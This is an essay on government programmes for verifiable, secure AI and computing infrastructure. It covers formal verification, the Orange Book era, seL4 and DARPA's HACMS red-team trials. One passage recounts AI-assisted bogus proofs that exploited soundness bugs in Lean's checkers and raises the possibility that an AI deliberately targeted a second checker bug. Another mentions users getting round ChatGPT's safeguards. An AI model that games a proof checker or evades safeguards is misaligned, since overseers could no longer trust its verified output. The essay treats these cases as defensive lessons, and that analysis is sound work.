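# State-led programmes for secure, verifiable AI infrastructure and formal verification

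## What governments would be paying for

Secure, verifiable AI infrastructure means the programs, chips and buildings that artificial intelligence runs on, built so that outsiders can check their security without relying on the owner's word. The United States was paying for "trusted" computers in the 1970s, long before AI models needed protection from theft. Interest has revived because AI systems now find flaws in ordinary software cheaply and write new software faster than anyone can check it. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann wants a British programme to close this gap between writing software and checking it.

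A government can pay for four kinds of things. It can buy software, such as a cryptographic library, that comes with a mathematical proof that it does what it should. It can buy hardware that blocks attacks even when the software contains mistakes. It can pay for data centres whose networks, locks and staff rules would keep a foreign intelligence service from copying an AI model. And it can pay for mechanisms that show what a set of chips has been doing, or that stop a running system, with evidence that they will work when needed. Money spent on one of these does little for the others. For example, verifying a program does not prevent the theft of the server it runs on.

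### A proof about a door

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification in every case that a model of the system covers. A keypad lock can illustrate the process.

The specification is a precise statement of what the lock must and must not do. Let *k* be the valid four-digit code. The specification is: after any sequence of events, the lock is open only if someone has entered *k* since it last closed.

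In the model, the lock has two states, open and closed, and starts closed. Two kinds of event can happen. When someone enters a code *c*, the lock opens if *c* = *k* and otherwise stays as it was. When someone shuts the door, the lock closes.

The proof is by induction on the number of events. At the start the lock is closed, so the specification imposes no requirements and holds. We then assume it holds after *n* events and consider the next one.

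- If someone shuts the door, the lock is closed and there is nothing to show.
- If someone enters *k*, the lock is open and *k* has just gone in, as the specification requires.
- If someone enters a wrong code, the lock keeps its state. Either it was closed, and there is nothing to show, or it was open, in which case someone had already entered *k* since the last closing, and that is still true.

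The model has no other events, so the specification holds after any number of events. A proof checker is a small program that reads an argument like this one, written in a formal language, and confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that tests compare a program with its specification on only finitely many inputs, whereas a proof covers them all. The lock accepts 10,001 different events at each step, so there are more than 10^40 possible sequences of ten events, too many to test. A tester may also not think to try the sequences that fail. Suppose a programmer adds one to a counter after each wrong code, resets it to zero after a right one, and has the lock open whenever the counter reads zero after an entry. If the counter is one byte wide, it rolls over from 255 to zero, so the 256th wrong code in a row opens the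 door. A tester who restarts the lock before each trial could try all 10,000 codes and never see this. Anyone attempting the proof would get stuck, because the step for wrong codes fails when the counter is at 255.

Anyone attempting the proof would get stuck if the model had one-byte counters. If the model instead treats the counter as a whole number that can grow forever, the proof succeeds, but the real door still opens. The proof applies only to the model, so somebody has to check by other means that the model represents the door accurately.

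The specification can also be wrong. A lock that never opens would satisfy the one above, which also needs a clause saying that *k* opens the lock. Even expert reviewers can miss this kind of mistake. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required that everything in the answer appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had rated it "strong". But an empty answer always satisfies it. The fix was to also require that everything appearing in both lists be in the answer. Automated tests on the specification found the flaw, but they depend on someone supplying examples of right answers, and Lahiri concedes that the user is the only final authority on what they meant.

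Real systems need far longer proofs than the lock does, but engineers have completed some. The operating-system kernel seL4, which the US defence research agency DARPA used in its HACMS programme, has a proof that extends down to its C code. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing cannot give strong assurance about AI models, and notes that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. The paper proposes the same parts as in the door example, a specification, a model and a verifier, but here the model must describe how the AI system affects the world, and the specification may have to define harm. There is no generally accepted way to write either.

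### Proofs that nobody reads

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by an AI in 13 million lines of Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs that a machine can check. No human will read it, but it can still be believed because checking a proof is a separate task from finding one. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a formal proof to a certificate in cryptography because a small trusted program can confirm it, however much untrusted searching went into producing it. The checker rejects the proof if it contains a false step, whether the AI made a mistake or meant to deceive.

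The Lean reference manual puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same class as malicious ones and recommends a procedure for checking them. A person writes the theorem in a file that the AI cannot change. The AI's proof then goes through an isolated part of the computer, and several independently written checkers examine it. Another tool confirms that the theorem is still the one the person wrote and that the proof adds no extra assumptions. The manual warns that even then, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement the person intended.

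The checker is also a program and can have bugs, as a case in 2026 showed. In July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", made with AI help, of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a gap in the core checker let a malicious program obtain a proof of any statement, true or false. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the bogus proof also passed a slightly out-of-date copy of nanoda, an independent checker, but only by exploiting a second, unrelated bug there. Having several checkers made it harder to get a bogus proof accepted, but not impossible, and Kumar could not rule out that the AI had read about the second bug.

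In the September case, the security firm Trail of Bits' post *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a proof a few lines long that Lean marks as finished. The proof exploits an optional shortcut, outside the core checker, by which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the answer as an assumption. For one text-handling function, the compiled code and the official definition gave different results, one empty and the other not. This creates a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Asking Lean to list the proof's assumptions would have revealed the shortcut. The case for trusting an AI's proof therefore rests on keeping the trusted part of the system small, because each convenience that enlarges it gives the AI more to attack.

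### What has to be right

Security engineers call that trusted part the trusted computing base. The official US definition, in NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, covers all the hardware, firmware and software that enforce a security policy. For a proof, it should also include the assumptions, because a false assumption can undermine the guarantee as much as a faulty chip can.

An experiment from spring 2026 suggests that proofs can keep errors out of the code they cover, but that serious flaws can remain in the code around it. Lean (2026) reported that a general-purpose AI had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, although that theorem would also hold for a program that compresses nothing. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a test in which another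 AI attacked the code with the proofs removed, without being told that any of it had been verified. Over about 19 hours, it ran 105 million trials with deliberately malformed inputs and found no memory errors in the verified application code. It did find a way to crash the unverified part that reads archive files. It also found a serious memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code beneath every Lean program, which the proofs assume to be correct. This was one weekend's attack on one library, so the sample is small.

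The flaw in the runtime was a failure of memory safety, the guarantee that a program accesses only the memory it is allowed to use. For example, the keypad lock might set aside four cells of memory for the code and keep its "door open" flag in the fifth. If nothing stops a visitor from typing five digits, the last one overwrites the flag. Advisers to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) describe such errors as reading or writing in the wrong space; a related kind involves memory that the program has already given back. The older languages C and C++ leave the programmer to prevent these errors. Newer ones such as Rust have the compiler do most of the checking, and CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), issued with the National Security Agency, recommends them as the most comprehensive defence. Chips can also enforce memory safety. Memory safety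 is a much weaker property than correctness, since a memory-safe lock may still open for the wrong code.

A side channel is a leak of information through physical effects such as timing or power use. Suppose the lock checks a four-digit code one digit at a time and rejects it at the first mismatch. A guess with a correct first digit then takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who times the failures can find each digit in turn, in at most 40 tries instead of 10,000. The lock still meets its specification, because the door opens only for the valid code. The proofs of the seL4 kernel have the same limit. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the kernel's confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists them as work in progress.

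### Checking a machine from a distance

Everything so far assumes that we know which program a machine is running, which is uncertain when the machine is in someone else's building. Attestation is cryptographic evidence from a device about its own hardware and software. Typically the chip holds a secret key from its manufacturer, computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and signs the fingerprint. RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* describes a scheme in which a verifier compares this evidence with a policy and passes the result to whoever has to decide whether to trust the device, such as a bank that refuses to deal with a computer in an unknown state. That could also be a government that wants to know what a foreign data centre is doing with its chips. But a signed fingerprint only identifies the software and doesn't show that it is any good, and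 anyone who extracts the key from the chip can sign a false one.

The most valuable thing in an AI data centre is usually the model weights, the trained numbers that hold a model's abilities, because anyone who copies them has the model. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research institute RAND and the head of a security firm identified 38 ways of attacking the weights and defined five levels of protection. The talk *Security* describes the first level as keeping out amateurs and the fifth as meant for a site that a state's hackers have made their priority target. Even the fifth would leave the know-how behind the weights exposed. RAND observes in a later study that a company can gather its weights in one place and guard them, but the know-how is spread over documents, conversations and people's heads.

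### Whether the public should pay

The usual argument for public money is that security is largely a public good. Once someone has proved a cryptographic library correct, everyone can use the proven version at no further cost, and whoever paid for the proof has no easy way to charge them. Each firm therefore has an incentive to wait for another to pay. The problem is worst for open-source libraries, because many commercial products depend on them and their maintainers often have nothing to sell. The Australian Cyber Security Centre has examined how much code in critical open-source projects is written in memory-unsafe languages, where it says mistakes are inevitable.

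Flaws also tend to harm people who had no part in making them. CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* notes that customers spend heavily on patching and on cleaning up after incidents. With AI, the harm to outsiders could be greater. A developer whose model weights are stolen loses a commercial lead, but the public would suffer much more if the thief could use them to build weapons, and nothing obliges the developer to budget for that harm.

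Buyers also cannot see quality. A formally verified keypad lock looks just like an unverified one and costs more. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the term for defective used cars. If customers cannot tell good products from bad, they will not pay extra for good ones, and makers stop supplying them.

These are reasons to expect too little spending on security, but they don't show how large the shortfall is, and some large firms plainly have their own reasons to spend. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) estimates that Google's Android has about 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines of Rust, against roughly 1,000 per million in its older C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in five million lines, so it could be well off, but even a rate ten times higher would be far below the rate for C and C++. Google's engineers also had to withdraw their larger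 Rust changes about a quarter as often as their larger C++ changes. A company does not need a subsidy to make a change that gives it both safer code and faster work.

Firms also sometimes pay for shared goods. A non-profit maintains Lean. It began a five-year mission in 2023 under Convergent Research as a focused research organisation, a time-limited body set up to reach one technical goal. Its largest single donation came from Amazon in July 2026, according to Lean's own history of the project. Defenders of public funding can reply that Amazon and Google, unlike the maintainer of a small library, are big enough to recover much of the benefit themselves.

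Opponents also argue that states choose technologies badly. An official choosing among research proposals, like other buyers, cannot judge quality, and is spending other people's money. Technology may also change faster than budgets do. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme set aside £18 million in its 2024 plan for adapting AI models to its purposes, but Ammann reports that it later moved the money to software tools because AI had advanced faster than expected. That change could count against the original plan or in favour of the people who revised it. The programme's funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, aims to back only work that is unlikely to happen without it, which is the right test. Judging whether a programme has passed requires knowing what private firms were already doing when the funding began and who kept using the results after it ended.

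## The US trusted computer programme of the 1970s to 1990s

In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one computer at once, so secret and unclassified work could sit in the same machine's memory. The US Air Force's transport command mostly flew ordinary cargo but occasionally used the same aircraft for secret missions. By 1970 it wanted to handle both on one computer that staff without security clearance could also use. Lipner (2015) recalls in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that a Defense Department task force had just advised that nobody could do this safely with the technology of the day. Lipner worked on the problem at MITRE, a government-funded research centre that advised the Air Force, and later at a computer manufacturer.

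### A kernel small enough to check

In 1972 the Air Force commissioned a panel of experts to find a solution. The panel set out its plan in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) and urged the Air Force to begin "without delay". According to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), the panel thought the lack of a secure shared computer was costing the Air Force $100 million a year, and proposed spending $8 million on research and development. Red teams, then called tiger teams, had broken into every system they seriously attacked. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that patched systems were easier to break into the next time, because the patches introduced new flaws.

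The panel wanted to put every decision about access into one piece of software, which became known as the security kernel. The kernel had to be tamper-proof, check every request for data, and be small enough for people to analyse completely. If it was correct, secrets would be safe even if an enemy wrote the rest of the operating system.

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working at MITRE, proposed two main rules for a kernel to enforce. A program may not read files above its user's clearance, and it may not write to a file with a lower classification than one it is reading. The second rule guards against Trojan horses. If an officer with top-secret clearance runs a game written by a spy, the game has the officer's clearance and can read top-secret files. Without the second rule, it could copy them into an unclassified file for the spy to collect. Bell and LaPadula showed by induction, much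 as in the keypad lock proof, that a system that starts secure and makes only permitted changes stays secure.

Real computers had leaks that the rules did not cover. Suppose an operating system blocks changes to a file while another program is reading it. A top-secret program cannot write to an unclassified file, but it can time its reads of that file. An uncleared program that keeps trying to write to the file can record each refusal as a one and each success as a zero, and so receive a secret message without either program breaking a rule. Engineers call this a covert channel. They could not remove every such channel from a shared machine, so they settled for slowing them down.

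Some programs also had to be exempt from the rules. The program that manages a shared printer has to read top-secret documents and still write unclassified ones to the print queue, so someone has to check that it never mixes them up. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described a system that responded to any request by lowering everything in the system to the lowest classification. McLean claimed that Bell and LaPadula's theorem still held for this system. Specialists disagreed about whether this refuted Bell and LaPadula's model.

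### Unfinished kernels

MITRE's first demonstration kernel, for a small computer, had only about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions. Work on larger systems went badly. Roger Schell, the Air Force major who had commissioned the 1972 study, arranged a kernel-based rebuild of Multics, a time-sharing system with unusually good security. The funding collapsed in 1976, which Lipner blames on senior Air Force executives who believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving. *Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project* (Schroeder, Clark and colleagues, 1977) summarised three years of work at MIT on simplifying the core of Multics so that it might become feasible to audit.

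Other projects never finished their proofs. Researchers at SRI International, a Californian institute, began the Provably Secure Operating System in 1973 and wrote a 400-page specification. Seven years later they suggested that its initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system". A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified only 35 to 40% of a kernel.

The Defense Department ordered a secure network, Autodin II, without properly defining "kernel" or the formal specification it wanted. A dispute over the meaning of "formal specification" went to court. The network fell two and a half years behind schedule, and in 1982 the department cancelled it in favour of a more conventional design that relied on encryption.

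By then Stephen Walker, who ran computer security policy at the Pentagon, had changed the strategy so that companies would build secure products for everyone at their own expense and the government would grade them. Walker proposed an evaluation centre at the civilian National Bureau of Standards. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), Admiral Bobby Inman, objected and threatened to go to the President, then offered to house the centre at the NSA. It opened there in 1981.

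### The Orange Book

The centre published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria in 1983, and the final version became a Defense Department standard in 1985. It became known as the Orange Book because of the colour of its cover. It sorted products into seven classes, each including the requirements of the classes below it. The last column of the table totals the evaluations that Lipner lists for 1984 to 1998, counting new versions of a product separately.

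| Class | Main demand | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| D | None: minimal protection | – |
| C1 | Users can control who sees their files | 1 |
| C2 | Finer control, and a record of who did what | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels on files, with rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A design based on a documented formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
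| A1 | A proof, using approved software, that the specification fits the model | 4 |

Even A1 did not require a proof about the program itself. For the keypad lock, an A1 developer would have had to prove that the design opens only for the right code, and then use ordinary engineering methods to show that the software followed the design. Early drafts included a higher class, A2, with proofs about the program, but this later became a section on future possibilities. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite an estimate from the period that a highly trained specialist could verify two to six lines of code a day, and that fewer than 200 such people existed. At that rate, a kernel of 10,000 lines would have taken one specialist roughly seven to twenty years.

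Robert Boyer and J. Moore, who had built one of the leading theorem provers, called this kind of design proof a "travesty of mathematical proof". They particularly distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while another wrote and checked the specifications. Peter Neumann of SRI thought proofs about code were a poor use of effort, because the manufacturer would be three or four versions further on by the time anyone finished one, and the proof would be worthless if the specification was wrong. He wanted to look for mistakes in the design first. This was probably the better advice for the 1980s, though the seL4 proof did later cover the code.

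Developers of the approved proof tools had to convert them to run on the centre's Multics machine just as everyone else was moving to stand-alone computers, and the government then restricted export of the tools. NIST (1985) lists the standard's companion guide on formal verification systems with a date of April 1989, four years after the first A1 rating.

Teams from the government and its research centres evaluated the products, and manufacturers soon found that they and the evaluators interpreted the criteria differently. A draft of the Orange Book had named IBM's RACF, an add-on for controlling access to files, as a likely C2 product. In 1984 RACF received only the lower C1 rating, apparently because it did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. A 1988 entry in an online forum shared by evaluators and manufacturers defined "security relevant" as anything that the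 evaluators felt might be relevant. Evaluators demanded design documents even for the lower classes, and companies hired people to write documents that their own programmers did not use.

An evaluation could take years. Work on Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, began in 1984, and the devices received their A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation.

### SCOMP, which sold fewer than 30

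In 1985, Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor, or SCOMP, became the first product to reach A1. Honeywell had started it as a companion machine for the rebuilt Multics, and the Pentagon's research agency continued to support it when that project ended. The kernel had about 10,000 lines of code, and another 10,000 lines outside it had to be trusted. The proof tools were slow and could not process the whole specification, so the engineers did much of the analysis by hand.

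Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original machines and never broke even. When the company planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating might increase sales by 5% at best compared with B3. Honeywell gave up formal work and aimed for B3.

The Orange Book gave buyers an official security label, yet most of those who could understand it still would not pay for the top grade. This counts against the argument that good security fails to sell because buyers cannot see it.

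Reaching A1, the top grade, was expensive. In 1967 an NSA official predicted that a properly designed system would probably cost no more than 10% extra. According to time records from 1987 to 1992 for LOCK, a later Honeywell project, the formal work for A1 added about 58% to the cost of developing the security-critical software. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but the early estimate looks very optimistic.

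### Digital's VAX kernel, which never went on sale

Digital Equipment Corporation conceived its own A1 system in 1981, a security kernel that would let several operating systems safely share one of the company's VAX computers. A research prototype was running by 1984. The developers kept their computer in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, disconnected from the company's network, so that nobody could plant a backdoor in the code.

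The kernel grew to almost 50,000 executable statements. Its designers never completed the formal specification, but they were confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating, and customer trials that began in late 1989 went well. Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small and that cancelling was a better business decision than selling "an unprofitable offering".

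By then the VAX model it ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. The team had saved time by leaving out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting office computers, and potential users complained. Many customers had also moved from shared machines to individual workstations. Digital needed State Department permission to export a system in class B3 or A1, which would probably have interfered with sales even to close NATO allies. The company had plans to fix the technical problems but doubted that sales would cover the cost.

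Some of the kernel's developers thought there were enough customers. Lipner had an interest in defending the decision, but SCOMP's sales suggest it was sound.

### Why buyers stayed away

Development and evaluation took so long that secure products were out of date when they arrived. Buyers chose newer, cheaper products instead, so the few sales of secure products had to cover all their costs, which kept their prices high. The makers of Britain's memory-safe CHERI chips have since had to wait for buyers too.

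The government could have broken this circle by buying what it had asked for. A SCOMP veteran told MacKenzie and Pottinger that agencies put strict security requirements in their requests for bids, then waived or weakened them. *NetTop 8 Years Later*, a retrospective on a later attempt to secure government computers, adds that none of the high-assurance systems seemed able to cope with the arrival of the Internet. Even national security agencies wanted cheap workstations running Windows.

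Other customers had less reason to buy. Banks worried more about people altering records than reading them, and companies had no use for top-secret labels. The military's needs were changing too. In an experiment with secure electronic mail, the Naval Research Laboratory found a system built on Bell and LaPadula's rules almost unusable.

In 1987 the government set a more modest goal. Under the slogan "C2 by '92", it required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The policy worked, largely because most manufacturers were already putting their standard operating systems through C2 evaluation, and agencies would have found it hard to buy anything else. But C2 was not a demanding standard, and in 1996 Windows NT's C2 rating applied only to a computer with no network connection and its floppy disk drives disabled.

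The Orange Book classes that demanded strong evidence also demanded elaborate military functions, so a simple device with an excellent proof had no suitable class. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a practitioner's post for the standard's thirtieth anniversary, calls its packages of requirements well thought out but too rigid for many other uses. European governments graded functions and assurance separately. The international Common Criteria largely followed their approach and replaced the Orange Book in 1999.

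The new system kept much of the old paperwork. Independent researchers were by then publishing flaws in commercial software, and products that had passed an evaluation withstood attacks no better than those that had not. In 2014 the US body that runs the scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost, and it limited itself to testing specific features.

### What survived

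Some of the people involved think the technology was better than its sales suggested. Schell and Paul Karger had helped break into Multics in the 1970s, but *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) maintains that the Multics of that decade was more secure than the systems in use in 2002. Both had spent years on the kernel approach, so they were hardly neutral, but they also knew the weaknesses of Multics better than almost anyone.

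The programme also trained people and paid for tools. Grants for secure computing supported much of the early American work on machine-assisted proof, including projects that used Boyer and Moore's prover. Security engineers still use the term "trusted computing base". Versions of Linux and Solaris offer access rules that users cannot override, though mainly for specialised customers, and a descendant of SCOMP was still on sale in 2014. In *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*, Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko (2012) drew on the cancelled VAX kernel for advice on building secure systems.

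Lipner accepts that the features C2 required are now common but leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them anyway. He thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good because it led researchers and companies into unproductive work. This judgement seems fair for the evaluations, which took up most of the manufacturers' effort, but may be too harsh on the research of the 1970s, which produced most of the lasting ideas before the Orange Book existed.

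### VIPER and the meaning of "verified"

Britain had a dispute over VIPER, a microprocessor that the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed in the 1980s for systems in which a failure could kill people. The chip was deliberately simple. It left out interrupts, the signals that make a processor switch tasks, because they make its behaviour harder to analyse.

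The designers described VIPER at several levels of detail, from what each instruction should do down to individual logic gates. A full proof would have connected every level to the next. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University used a theorem prover to connect the top levels but completed only part of the proof for the more detailed design below them. For the gates, the laboratory relied on systematic simulation. Cohn warned that a proof could only be about a description of the chip, and that people were claiming too much for VIPER's proof.

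A small company, Charter Technologies, sold VIPER commercially as a microprocessor proved to meet its formal specification. In 1990 two American specialists reviewed the work for NASA and concluded that nobody had formally verified the chip in the usual sense. Charter, which had sold few of the chips, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, alleging that the ministry had misrepresented what its laboratory had proved. The ministry contested the claim. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on what a seller must prove before calling a chip verified.

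## DARPA's HACMS programme and the seL4 kernel

The planners of 1972 wanted a security kernel small enough for people to check completely, but even for the A1 systems that followed, the proofs covered only the designs. In July 2009 a team at NICTA, a publicly funded Australian research centre, finished a proof that covered the code of a practical kernel, seL4. Three years later DARPA began a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) to find out whether software of this kind could keep hackers out of aircraft and cars.

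### What the proof establishes

A kernel is the core program of an operating system. It controls access to memory, the processor and devices, and carries messages between other programs. The hardware lets it do anything, so an attacker who finds a flaw in the kernel can often take over the whole machine. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code. seL4 is a microkernel, which keeps only the functions that need full privileges and leaves the rest, such as file systems, to ordinary programs. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, a language close to the processor's own instructions.

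A program running on seL4 can use a piece of memory or send a message to another program only if it holds a capability that allows it to, which works like a key that nobody can forge. The system's designer decides which capabilities each program starts with, and two programs whose capabilities give them access to nothing in common should be unable to affect each other.

The main theorem about seL4 is that its C code never does anything its specification does not allow. The seL4 team proved this by a method called refinement, which the keypad lock can illustrate. The lock's specification has two states, open and closed, while a program that runs the lock has only bytes in memory. We define which contents of memory count as "open" and which as "closed". Then we show that if the program and the specification are in matching states before an event, they are also in matching states after it. By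 induction, their states match after any number of events. The seL4 team did this in two stages, first from an abstract specification to a working prototype, and then from the prototype to the C code.

Refinement means later proofs take less work, because anything proved about the short specification in this way also holds for the code. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) describes subsequent proofs of integrity, meaning that a program cannot change data without authority, and confidentiality, meaning that it cannot learn information without authority. The confidentiality proof took 3.4 person-years, including preparing the specification. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving it directly about the C code would have taken at least 20. The team also showed that the machine code does what the C code does, so users need not trust the compiler.

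Testing and student projects found 16 bugs in seL4's C code before the proof of that code began in earnest, and the proof uncovered another 144, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the processor behaves as its model describes. In 2009 it also assumed that the assembly code and the 1,200 lines of C that start the system were correct.

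The confidentiality proof also assumes that the designer has handed out the capabilities correctly, that devices do not write to memory without going through the processor, and that nothing interrupts the processor except its timer. Without other interrupts, the software has to check each device's status repeatedly. These restrictions are common for kernels of this type, but they would be awkward on an ordinary server, whose disks and network cards normally write directly to memory and interrupt the processor.

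The models behind the proof also contain no clock, so the proof does not cover timing channels. They include little detail about caches, the small, fast memories that programs on the same processor share. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is not "an iron-clad statement of security".

### Twenty-seven person-years

Klein and colleagues break the effort down as follows.

| Work | Person-years |
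|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Specifications and correctness proof for seL4 | 11.5 |
| Proof of a faster route for messages | 0.4 |
| Integrity and confidentiality proofs | 4.1 |
| Proof that the machine code matches the C code | 2 |

Published totals for the effort differ because they cover different work. Trustworthy Systems gives about 25 person-years for everything up to 2009, including the design of the kernel and the new tools. Ammann gives about 27 person-years for verifying 9,300 lines, without a breakdown. That figure may come from the proof work in the table, which adds up to 27 person-years excluding kernel design. The 9,300 lines are the C and assembly code combined, and the 2009 proof covered only 7,500 of them.

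Neither total is a good guide to the effort a second kernel would take, because the tools now exist. Trustworthy Systems thinks it could repeat the whole job in less than ten person-years. The proof also has to be updated when the kernel changes. Verifying one later change to the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next, took nine person-months.

seL4's proof came with little loss of speed. The kernel needs 227 processor cycles to pass a short message between programs, while a comparable kernel without a proof needs 206.

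### Vehicles for the red team

HACMS ran in three 18-month phases. Its air team consisted of NICTA, the avionics company Rockwell Collins, the software firm Galois, Boeing and the University of Minnesota. Their project lasted from August 2012 to April 2017 and cost US$18 million, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. Other HACMS researchers worked on ground vehicles, so the whole programme cost more.

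Researchers developed their methods on an open vehicle that anyone in the programme could study, and the maker of a restricted military vehicle then applied those methods to its own vehicle. The air team's open vehicle was a hobby quadcopter, and its military vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a two-tonne helicopter about ten metres long.

Aviation Today (2016) reported that the red team came from the research firm Draper and a security-testing company, AIS. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the attackers could read all the source code and design documents. They could not touch the vehicles, because DARPA cared most about attacks that an enemy could launch on many vehicles at once. The rules also required everyone to treat the hardware as correct.

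The red team first spent six weeks testing the original vehicles and found serious flaws in all of them. It took control of the quadcopter in flight. The team also broke into the helicopter's computer within an hour, although Boeing's engineers had been confident that the computer was immune to attack.

In the first phase, the air team rebuilt the quadcopter's software, writing about 80,000 lines of what it called high-assurance code. Much of this was in Ivory, a new language from Galois whose rules prevent memory errors. The team proved that the software was memory-safe, that it discarded any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that it eventually acted on every valid message that reached it. The red team then had another six weeks with the source code and failed to break in by radio. Because the quadcopter did not yet run seL4, this result is evidence for the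 security of the language and the message checks but not of the kernel.

seL4 arrived on the quadcopter in the second phase, on a new computer that handled communications. The air team deliberately put unverified software on the same computer, a copy of Linux running a camera program, and relied on seL4 to keep it apart from everything else. Boeing arranged the helicopter's software similarly. This time the red team started inside, with full administrator rights over Linux. After six weeks it still could not get out of its partition or disturb the flight of either aircraft. In one test it attacked from inside the quadcopter's Linux while the aircraft was flying. The camera program was destroyed, but the quadcopter flew on.

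At the end of the programme, the red team reported no memory errors or isolation failures in the verified components it examined. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues) quotes the team's view that the vehicles resisted most forms of attack "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems".

### Who was in the helicopter

The Unmanned Little Bird, which Ammann describes as a "manned helicopter", is optionally piloted. It can fly itself but usually carries a safety pilot who can switch off the automatic system. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the air team's final report, describes two demonstrations, both with a safety pilot aboard. On 24 July 2015 the helicopter flew with seL4 on its mission computer to show that it still handled normally. On 9 February 2017 it faced two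 attacks that the red team and Boeing had prepared in advance, one from a compromised maintenance device and the other from altered camera software.

DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study on the agency's website, says that two test pilots were on board during an attack and that the team was willing to risk their lives. The risk seems overstated, since the final report notes that the safety pilot's ability to take over kept the flight safe whatever changes the team made to the mission computer. The team was also more cautious than the case study suggests. It used only a simulator to test new software for detecting whether the helicopter was on the ground, because it thought a demonstration near the ground was too dangerous even with a pilot.

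### Verifying the walls

The helicopter's mission computer originally ran 87,000 lines of C++. Proving it all correct at the rate of the seL4 proof would have taken more than a hundred person-years. Boeing instead divided the software by how much harm it could do. It rewrote the part that directs the flight in Ivory, and put the old code for the camera and the data recorder into separate Linux partitions on top of seL4. The flight-control computer kept an unverified commercial operating system, and its innermost control loop stayed in the old C. The team accepted this because outsiders could reach that computer only through the mission computer.

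The approach saves work mainly because, if a small kernel reliably keeps programs apart, engineers can leave most of them unverified and concentrate on the few that matter. Fisher and colleagues compare the approach to protecting an old building from earthquakes by lifting it onto new foundations. Boeing's own engineers did most of the conversion, which shows that people who had not invented the tools could use them.

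Isolated programs still have to exchange data, however, and isolation does not check whether that data is true. In one mode the Little Bird circles whatever point its camera is aimed at, so the camera software legitimately influences where the helicopter flies. Someone who controls that software can send false positions without breaking out of the partition. The altered camera software in the 2017 demonstration did this, and isolation alone would not have stopped it. The helicopter stayed in its zone because of a geofence, a separate program that holds the aircraft back when it is about to cross a boundary. The team had proved the geofence correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. This defence still required someone to foresee the problem, and the geofence could only enclose a rectangle on a map.

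Anjana Rajan makes the same objection more generally in a keynote in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). Each component may behave exactly as proved while the whole system remains unpredictable.

### Did HACMS prove the software secure?

DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) claims that a proof that software does only what it should "implies someone cannot hack it". Fisher and colleagues, who include managers of the programme, are more careful, stressing that the results hold only if the assumptions do and that the guarantees may be weaker than the user needs.

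The term "high-assurance" covered very different levels of proof. The quadcopter's 80,000 lines of code were memory-safe, but the team had not proved all of them correct. Full correctness proofs covered seL4 and a few other small components.

seL4's proofs also depend on the type of processor. The original ones were for ARM chips, and the helicopter's mission computer used an Intel chip. An overview by Trustworthy Systems lists a proof of functional correctness for 64-bit Intel-type processors, and another for the ARM features that support virtual machines such as the quadcopter's copy of Linux. It does not list the security proofs for either. DARPA's statement that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition therefore seems to go further than the mathematics.

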